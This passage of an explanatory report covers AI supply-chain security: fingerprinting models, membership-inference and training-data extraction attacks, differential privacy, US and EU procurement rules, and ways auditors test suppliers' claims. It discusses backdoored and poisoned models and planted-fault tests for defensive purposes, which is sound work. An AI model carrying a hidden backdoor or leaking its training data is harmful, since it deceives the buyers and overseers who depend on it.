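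A fingerprint identifies the model itself. The supplier can train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, and later put the same questions to a suspected copy. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving each answer, the chance of five correct answers would be one in 10¹⁵. The supplier should publish a hash of the questions and answers beforehand, or sceptics could suspect that the supplier chose them after studying the suspected copy.

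Fingerprints work best for identifying stolen model files. A student model trained on the original's ordinary answers may not inherit the fingerprint, because its training data will rarely include the secret questions. A planted fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor, so a supplier that uses one should tell any assessor who scans the model. A model that calls itself by another company's name is much weaker evidence of copying than a fingerprint, because its training data may include such statements from the web.

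A watermark can show which customer's copy of a model leaked, but it can't undo the leak. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model and said the copy was watermarked, but by then anyone could download it.

### Recovering training data from a model

A model can reveal its training data even if nobody steals the dataset. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners distinguish three kinds of attack. Model inversion gives general insight into the data, membership inference shows whether a particular record was in the training data, and training data extraction recovers actual content.

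Membership inference uses the effect that Choi and colleagues used to check training records: a model tends to make smaller errors on examples it has seen. An attacker who has a record *d* can guess that it was in the training set if

error on *d* < τ,

where τ is a threshold based on similar records that the model has not seen. A competitor with its own photograph of a power station could try this on the drone's detector to learn whether the manufacturer had trained on the same picture.

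The attack is usually unreliable against large language models, which are trained on most documents only a few times. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues tried a strong version that required many reference models, and its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unusual records can still be at much greater risk than average, and those may be the most sensitive.

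Attackers can extract training data by querying a model. In 2023, researchers spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text word for word, some with personal contact details. A supplier can test for this by giving the model the beginnings of training documents and checking whether it completes them. Outsiders can do the same only for text they already have. Removing duplicates from the training data helps, because models memorise repeated text much more readily. A filter can also block answers that match the training data exactly, but not close paraphrases.

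### Differential privacy and its cost

New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend removing unnecessary data, anonymising the rest and using differential privacy where possible. They caution that these methods reduce the damage from extraction but do not prevent it. This understates the protection offered by differential privacy, which mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single record.

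Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *A* be a training method with some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set *R* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) in *R*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*A*(*D*′) in *R*] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a photograph was in the training set. Ignoring δ, even a perfect analysis of the model can't justify more certainty than this:

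| ε | Largest change in probability (*e*<sup>ε</sup>) | Attacker's highest justified certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

To train a model with differential privacy, the supplier limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to every update. This hides individual records, but also rare patterns that the model should learn. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy with ε = 8 on a standard set of small photographs without extra training data, while ordinary training exceeds 95%.

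The loss is large for language models too. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has one billion weights and an ε of at most 2. It answered about 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with about 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google detected no memorisation in it, but said it was about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

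A buyer also needs to know what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences. For *k* related records, the effective ε can be *k* times as large. If 20 photographs show the same power station, an ε of 2 for each photograph can rise to 40 for the power station, which is too weak to be useful.

Nobody can determine ε from the finished weights, but an auditor can test the value the supplier states. The auditor asks the supplier to add some of a set of invented records to the training data, then measures how well an attacker can tell which ones the model saw. If the attacker succeeds more often than the stated ε allows, the supplier's claim is false. If the attacker fails, a better attack might still succeed, so the buyer also needs evidence that the supplier added the agreed noise during training.

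## What do laws, standards and contracts require of suppliers?

Suppliers mostly choose for themselves whether to use the protections described so far. Governments have begun to make some of them compulsory, but several of the strictest rules don't apply yet, and the most detailed ones are voluntary. This was the position in November 2026:

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause 552.239-7001 | In force since 19 October 2026 | Companies that sell language model systems through GSA contracts |
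| US defence contract clause 252.204-7012 | In force | Defence contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Developers of these models |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Incident reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Makers of products that contain software |
| Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act | Enacted, but not yet applied | Companies that supply AI to the Department of Defense |
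| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Enacted, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Developers that sign it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code behind it | Voluntary | Any developer or operator of AI |
| Control overlays from NIST, the US standards institute | In development, and voluntary for most companies | Developers and users of AI |
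| US Senate bill S. 5601 | Proposed | The Pentagon's largest AI suppliers |

### Section 1513 and the missing framework

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, orders the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists the risks the framework must cover, including insiders, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft.

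The section covers the AI system and everything used to develop and deploy it: source code, weights, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. It makes sense to include the test software, because an attacker who alters it could make a bad model appear to pass.

A company is covered if it has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. If the drone manufacturer sold its drones to the army, it would probably be covered. Its annotation firm and fine-tuning contractor have no agreement with the department, so they would have new duties only if the eventual contract rule required the manufacturer to pass its duties on to them.

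Congress told the department to build on its existing schemes as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their computers. The strictest AI requirements, meant for the most capable models, must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

The section also requires the department to weigh the security benefits of a requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment before imposing it. The department must also tailor its requirements to each company's technology and tasks as far as practicable. Congress gave no formula for weighing benefits against delays, so the department has wide discretion. Hashing every checkpoint takes very little time and should be easy to justify. Exactly repeatable training, which can be much slower,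 would be harder to justify.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. The department only had to update Congress by 16 June 2026. It does not appear to have published either document by late November, so the section does not yet require anything of suppliers. CMMC is a discouraging precedent because it began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to come into effect.

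Section 1512 of the same act requires a department-wide policy on threats such as model tampering, model extraction and malicious model files, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It also required a report to Congress on security gaps by 31 August 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two more related sections. Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allows case-by-case waivers. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

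### The pause in defence certification

The department has meanwhile suspended the part of CMMC that would have relied least on suppliers' own claims. From 10 November 2026, this second phase would have required many contractors to get an independent assessment. The department paused it on 13 July, and MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a memo of 3 September directed contracting officers to remove the requirement from both new and existing contracts. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme.

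Contractors still have to meet the underlying security standard, NIST SP 800-171, as the Department of War (2026) confirmed in its instructions to contracting officers. They assess their own compliance, with some checks by the government. The standard covers ordinary computer security, such as who can log in and how a company stores files. Meeting it would make the drone manufacturer's checkpoints harder for a thief to reach, but the standard does not require checking them for backdoors.

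A supplier that falsely certifies its security can face liability even if no attacker gets in. On 3 November the US Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related defence and aerospace contractors. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government accused them of claiming payment while knowing that they had not met their security obligations. It alleged missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and an unsuitable cloud service, but no particular cyberattack or data breach.

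### GSA's clause for language models

On 28 September 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, issued clause 552.239-7001. It took effect three weeks later. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is an important feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause therefore doesn't cover the drone's object detector. It would probably cover the manufacturer's service for writing inspection reports if the manufacturer sold it to a federal agency.

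The contractor must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. Lawyers call this a flow-down. The contractor must also check that these subcontractors can protect the data. It can rely on their attestations and existing audit reports, so some of the evidence comes from the subcontractors themselves.

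The notice periods depend on the event:

| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | 30 calendar days before the change |
| Model's developer withdraws it | 5 business days after the developer's notice |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor actually knows of it |
| Security incident affecting government data in a language model | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates until it is resolved |

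After an incident, the contractor must also preserve evidence for 90 days. Emergency changes have separate rules so that a supplier can fix a security flaw without waiting a month.

Thirty days would give an agency time to test a replacement model. But the rule depends on the contractor's honesty, because customers often can't detect an unannounced substitution. At the end of the contract, the contractor must normally delete all government data, including model weights fine-tuned for the government, and document the deletion. This requirement also depends on the contractor's honesty, because the agency can't easily confirm that no copy remains.

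GSA changed the clause after contractors objected to the first draft. The revised draft of June 2026 applied only to language models that process government data, according to PilieroMazza (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA also dropped a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", protected trade secrets from the documentation duties, and gave contractors a chance to correct faults before it ended a contract.

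### A bill for the largest suppliers, and NIST's overlays

US senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. The bill would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that, to be covered, such a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A large integrator could therefore be covered without training any models itself.

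These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent models and weights from being stolen or tampered with. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to tell the department about known or suspected theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, within 72 hours if the incident posed an acute national security risk.

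The bill would mainly require companies to disclose their security measures. A company with weak measures could comply by describing them accurately, though the department might then refuse to buy from it. The bill was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee in October, and both chambers would have to pass it before it could become law.

NIST is working on more practical instructions. It publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US agencies must use for their systems. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to five AI use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. This overlay would fit the drone's detector best, because it covers organisations that fine-tune a model to classify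 or predict things.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Where appropriate, the provider must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, "model poisoning" (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training), misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

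The phrase "where appropriate" lets the provider decide which measures are needed. The reference to unauthorised third parties fits an outsider who poisons a website better than a provider that plants a backdoor in its own model. Such a provider would probably break other duties in the act, such as those on risk management, but the security paragraph of Article 15 does not directly address this conduct.

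The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The AI Act leaves AI safety components in drones mainly to EU aviation law, and the European Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under that law.

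Providers can show that they comply with Article 15 by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, at the end of 2025. Delays to the AI Act's standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement. Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to persuade an assessor that its own choice of measures satisfies the article's general wording.

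The EU AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

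Under that chapter, developers state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. RAND's third security level covers a similar list of attackers. Developers also keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the files, and restrict access. The code also calls for background checks and independent security reviews. Developers have five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights. These measures offer little protection against poisoned training data because they mainly address unauthorised access and theft.

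### The Cyber Resilience Act and the UK's code

The Cyber Resilience Act will probably affect the drone manufacturer more directly. This EU regulation covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. It exempts products certified under aviation safety law, but small drones don't usually need that certification.

From December 2027, the manufacturer will have to protect the drone's programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes, provide security updates, and check the components it buys. It will also need a machine-readable list of at least the main software components. The list does not have to name training datasets, so it covers less than a full AI bill of materials. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting these requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the manufacturer's declaration shows the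 necessary level of protection.

The regulation's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These deadlines would apply if an intruder took over the drone update server, even if the intruder had not changed the model.

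In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification on the code that April and announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal.

The UK code is more specific about the supply chain than Article 15. Under the code, developers should record the web address of public training data and when they collected it, because they may discover poisoning only after training. They should also publish hashes of model components that they give to others and log changes to system prompts. Companies must be able to justify using a poorly documented component, and must rerun evaluations on models that they obtain from elsewhere. No law makes these requirements binding, but a buyer can bind a supplier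 to them by writing them into a contract.

### How the requirements compare

| Rule | Data provenance | Tamper protection | Theft | Incident notice | Subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Framework must address data poisoning | Framework must address tampering | Protection in proportion to the risk | Framework must include reporting | Depends on the future contract rule |
| GSA clause | Restricts training on government data | Notice of material changes | Safeguards for government data | 72 hours | Flow-down if they handle government data |
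| S. 5601 (proposed) | Report on supply chain security | Report on measures taken | Report on measures taken | 72 hours for acute risks | Covers some companies that use another developer's model |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Record where data came from | Measures against data and model poisoning | Measures against confidentiality attacks | Usually 15 days for serious incidents | Written agreements with component suppliers |
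| General-purpose AI code | Describe data sources | Access controls on weights | Encryption, device register and vetting | 5 days for serious security breaches | Information for companies that build on the model |
| Cyber Resilience Act | List of software components | Protection of programs and settings | Protection of stored data | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Checks on third-party components |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Source and date of public data | Hashes and change logs | Access controls | Support for affected users | Reasons for using undocumented components |

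The March 2026 joint guidance from Australia's cyber agency and its partners covers similar ground, but it is also voluntary.

Incident-reporting deadlines are the most precise of these requirements and the easiest to enforce, because an investigator can compare the date of discovery with the date of the report. They work best for stolen passwords and visible break-ins, but they don't help with a backdoor that nobody discovers, because the deadline starts at discovery. None of the rules requires a supplier to prove that the recorded training produced the delivered weights, and those that mention poisoning leave the choice of tests largely to the supplier or a later standard.

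The rules also differ in what triggers a report and who receives it, so one event can require several reports. Suppose a connected product sold in Europe runs a fine-tuned language model that contains US government data. If a thief copies the model, the supplier might have to notify a US agency within 72 hours and European authorities within 24 hours. GSA avoids some duplication by accepting certain existing federal reports.

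### The objection about cost and small suppliers

CMMC shows how expensive security rules can be. In explaining the pause, the Defense Department cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small company $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it may assess itself. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that these costs and long waits for auditors had led some small suppliers to reconsider defence work.

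Real quotations can be much lower than the official estimate. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, the head of a five-person company, told a congressional hearing on 18 November that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. He opposed weakening the rules, saying, "The answer is not to lower the bar; the threat is real." He wants the department to mark more clearly which information is sensitive, so that fewer companies need the expensive protection. He and another witness also proposed shared secure online environments where small suppliers could work with sensitive files without building their own systems.

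Both ideas could help small AI suppliers. The annotation firm could label the drone photographs on the manufacturer's secure system and never store a copy, which would make the firm much less exposed to theft. The manufacturer would still need to check the labels, because an annotator could deliberately mislabel photographs even on a secure system.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had a different objection, that compliance is a check at one moment and "doesn't equal security". This is true and applies strongly to AI, where one edit after an audit can change a model's behaviour. But it is a weak argument for relying on self-assessment, which is also a check at one moment and has less independent evidence behind it.

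Many contractors have continued with certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey in which 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. The survey's publisher, Redspin, employs certified assessors and so has an interest in the result, and the sample would not have included companies that had already left defence work. Only 23.3% of prime contractors in the survey, which deal directly with the government, were relaxing the paused requirements for their subcontractors, so a customer's contract can still require a supplier to meet rules the government has suspended.

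Freshfields, a law firm, argues that early investment in defence security has given some companies a valuable competitive edge. This is a good response to concerns about the burden of security requirements if a company can afford the investment, but it offers little to a small company that can't. For AI, section 1513 addresses those concerns better in principle, because it requires the department to tailor its requirements and consider the drawbacks of delay.

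### Integrators that do not control the model

An integrator may be responsible for a model it can't inspect or change. If the drone manufacturer builds its report-writing service on another company's model, only that company knows about a planned update or a break-in at its data centre. Yet GSA's clause requires the manufacturer to notify the government of either.

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties in GSA's June draft extended through the whole language model supply chain, including companies outside the main contract. In August, PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, told GSA that the proposed flow-down of these duties to suppliers was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Such a developer may not know who uses its model and has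 no reason to sign a subcontract.

The final clause partly answers the objection. Its flow-down requirement covers subcontractors that handle government data, so it seems not to reach a developer that only publishes weights. Some deadlines also start only when the integrator learns of a problem. But a developer that never sees government data can still plant a backdoor in the weights it publishes. The change leaves the integrator to manage that risk itself, by choosing a well-documented model, pinning its hash and testing it.

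An integrator that uses a closed model can ask the model's developer for advance notice of changes and prompt incident reports, but a small company has little power to make a large laboratory agree. The argument for holding the integrator responsible anyway is that the government agency has a contract with it and may have none with the developer. The integrator can also choose another model if the developer refuses reasonable terms, while the agency may not know which companies were involved.

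A more flexible approach is to ask suppliers for different evidence depending on their role. The Pentagon did this in October in its contract templates on political neutrality in language models, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The templates allow for differences in the information contractors can provide, which depends on their place in the supply chain and their relationship with the developer. For security, an integrator could similarly provide evidence about its own prompts, settings and fine-tuning, while the developer provided evidence about the base model. This would work only if a contract or law required the developer to do so.

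### "Supply chain risk" in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In US procurement law, "supply chain risk" is a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier. The Pentagon used two laws that allow this finding against Anthropic in March 2026, after a disagreement about permitted uses of the company's Claude models. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) calls this the first public designation of a US company under these laws, which aim to protect military systems from enemy sabotage or infiltration.

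Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department. The department demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

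National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Section 4713 of title 41 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design, integrity or operation. The dispute is about restrictions that Anthropic openly placed on its model rather than a hidden backdoor.

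The government argues that these restrictions could disable military systems during operations, and that it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's opinions. Anthropic argues that the designation was retaliation for its public views on AI safety and that it had no proper chance to respond. It also says that the law targets hostile foreign actors, and that the government's reading could apply to every contractor.

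Courts have ruled differently on the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under section 3252, finding that good-faith enforcement of usage restrictions did not fit the law's definition. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that section 4713 depends on what a supplier does to a product and does not require a bad motive.

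By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Almost every model developer can do both, which gives some support to Anthropic's concern about the ruling's reach. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors. However, section 4713 also requires findings that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The court accepted that the department had made those findings properly.

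On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

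Meanwhile, the ban remains in force for Defense Department work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. If the drone manufacturer had a Defense Department contract, it could not use Claude to write inspection reports for that contract, even if it could verify the model's weights and every instruction the model receives.

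## How do buyers and assessors test a supplier's claims?

Most of these rules rely on what suppliers report about their own security. Buyers can test these claims themselves or hire an assessor, but both can check only what the supplier lets them see.

### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose the fine-tuning contractor claims that nobody can replace a stored checkpoint without a second person's approval. The table ranks six kinds of evidence for this claim, from weakest to strongest.

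| Evidence | For the contractor's claim | Access needed | What a dishonest supplier could fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A manager confirms it in writing | None | Everything |
| Documents | The contractor hands over its policy and permission lists | Copies of internal files | Files written or edited for the assessment |
| Inspection of live systems | An engineer tries to overwrite a test checkpoint while the assessor watches | A visit or a shared screen | Settings changed for the day, or a tidy system shown in place of the real one |
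| Sampled records | The assessor picks 30 past changes and asks for both approvals | A complete list of changes and the right to choose | A list that leaves out awkward changes, or forged approvals |
| Planted faults | A volunteer submits an unapproved change without warning | Management's permission and secrecy from other staff | Unusual care, if someone leaks the date |
| Independent repetition | The assessor reruns the approved training job and checks that it produces the stored checkpoint | Data, code, checkpoints and computing power | Little in the repeated steps, but the inputs may already be poisoned |

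The order is approximate, because a written statement is stronger evidence if a false one can lead to a lawsuit, and repetition is weaker evidence if the assessor has to use the supplier's machines.

Samples also have to be large enough. If 250 of the drone's 50,000 photographs have malicious labels, a random sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including one, while a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. As with spot checks of training, the vendor has to commit to its data before the assessor chooses the sample.

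### Who does the assessing in CMMC

CMMC, the US certification scheme for defence contractors, uses three kinds of assessor. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes its levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
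| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | A government assessment centre, every three years |

At levels 2 and 3, the company must also confirm each year that it still complies. The requirement for outside assessments at level 2 remains on hold.

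The department scores companies on the 110 requirements. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so its score can fall as low as −203. The department's scoring manual, DoD (2020), assigns a confidence level of "Low" to scores that companies generate themselves. Government assessors can assign a medium level if they mainly review documents, or a high level if they also verify the controls in operation.

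Outside assessors are scarce. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counted 103 authorised assessment organisations in May and quoted one executive's estimate that 100,000 companies need CMMC level 2 certification and about 1% of them have it. To assess that many companies every three years, each organisation would have to complete more than six assessments a week.

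The assessors also need to be checked. The department's Inspector General examined 11 of these organisations in 2025. Wiley Rein's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* (2026) reports that two had received authorisation without signing the required background agreement and code of conduct. This weakens the case for trusting a certificate without further checks, though it doesn't show that their assessments were wrong.

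### How well self-assessment has worked

Evidence from defence contracting suggests that companies often overrate themselves. GAO traces CMMC's origin to a 2019 Inspector General report, which found that contractors did not consistently implement requirements they had already accepted. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* describes an older set of assessments by a security company. The contractors assessed knew about the rules and wanted to comply, but none met every requirement, and the average contractor had implemented only 39% of the controls.

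In GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*, Jacob Hill of the compliance company Summit 7 says that government assessors have told contractors with high self-assessed scores that their real scores were 100 to 150 points lower. That is between a third and a half of the whole scale. Hill doesn't say how many cases there were, and government assessors may concentrate on companies they already suspect.

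Contractors have also become less sure of their own scores. In a survey of 302 contractors reported by MeriTalk, the average score rose from 33 to 51 between 2025 and 2026, while the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Preparing for outside assessment may have made them check their scores more closely.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors, calls self-assessment a failure, but it has an interest in that conclusion. No published study seems to compare a large, random sample of self-assessed scores with independent ones, or to test whether companies with higher scores suffer fewer break-ins. The available evidence justifies checking a supplier's score, but not correcting it by a fixed amount.

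The department may still come to rely more on self-assessment. Its reform task force asked companies how to make better use of it, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. Leslie Beavers, a former senior technology official at the department, suggested to GovCIO Media that the government could combine self-assessment with scans of companies' public-facing systems. This would be cheap, but the scans wouldn't show whether an engineer can overwrite a checkpoint on an internal server.

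### What ISO/IEC 42001 and security audits examine

A CMMC assessor checks the computers around a model but not the model itself, and most other certificates have the same limitation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Its auditors check whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and followed its own procedures, including those for recording where data came from and choosing suppliers. They may read a model's test reports, but the standard does not require them to run the model or search its weights for a backdoor, so the contractor could hold a valid certificate and still deliver a backdoored detector.

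ISO/IEC 27001 takes a similar approach to information security in general. Accountants also write SOC 2 reports about service companies. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type II report is therefore better evidence that a supplier consistently restricts access to its model weights.

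A supplier can exclude its training machines from the scope of a security audit, so a buyer should read the scope before the conclusion. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* proposes accepting SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates as direct evidence in CMMC. This would spare small suppliers from proving the same access controls twice, but it would add no evidence about the training data or the model's behaviour.

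### Planted-fault tests

In a planted-fault test, an assessor secretly adds harmless faults to a supplier's work and counts how many the supplier's controls catch. For the drone, the faults could be marked photographs with wrong labels, or test copies of the detector with a few altered weights. Such a test can reveal failures that don't show up in documents. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, even though the screeners had detailed procedures.

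A senior manager at the supplier has to authorise the test. The assessor keeps a list of every planted item and gives a hash of the list to a third party beforehand, so that nobody can change the list unnoticed to improve the result. The assessor removes any planted items the supplier missed before they reach a real training run or a drone. The assessor also counts how many clean items the supplier rejected, because a supplier that rejected everything would catch every planted item.

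Suppose the supplier catches 18 of 20 faults. The best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, the supplier would catch 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were just under 99%, the supplier would catch 18 or fewer about as often. Even catching all 20 would leave a lower limit of 83%. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to 85–94%.

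The interval applies only to the kinds of fault the assessor planted, in the proportions planted. The 20 faults might be 12 mislabelled photographs, five files with wrong hashes, and three properly signed checkpoints with altered weights. If the two misses were both altered checkpoints, the supplier caught only one of those three, and the interval for that kind of fault runs from 1% to 91%. The assessor should therefore report each kind separately, and should change the selection every time because an attacker can choose a kind of fault that nobody planted.

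### Auditing data and weights that must stay secret

A supplier may refuse to hand over its weights, and an assessor may refuse to reveal the test data because the supplier could train on it. The assessor could work in a locked room at the supplier's office, but the supplier would then control the computers.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment that neither side controls:

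1. The auditor agrees on the test program and data with a regulator.
2. The supplier and auditor check which software the protected environment has loaded, then send it the encrypted model, test program and data.
3. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The processor signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, program and data. The statement goes into a public log.

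The audit hides the test questions from the supplier and the model's weights from the auditor. If the supplier also runs its service in the kind of secure environment used for the audit, customers can check that their answers come from the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this after an accident to prove that the car's model had passed its audit. A drone operator could do the same if the drone's chip can produce a trustworthy record of which model it ran.

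The prototype tested a language model with eight billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip appears to exclude the protection, which would raise it to about 48 times. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support protected execution.

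The prototype also had to compress the model to four bits per weight, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The paper suggests that a supplier could audit the compressed copy and deploy the original, with a signed statement that one came from the other. But compression can activate a hidden backdoor, so it is safer to audit the exact file customers will use.

Both sides also have to trust the maker of the protected hardware. Running the audit on several makers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the weights. The signature proves that the test ran, but not that it was a good test.

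### Who pays and chooses the auditor

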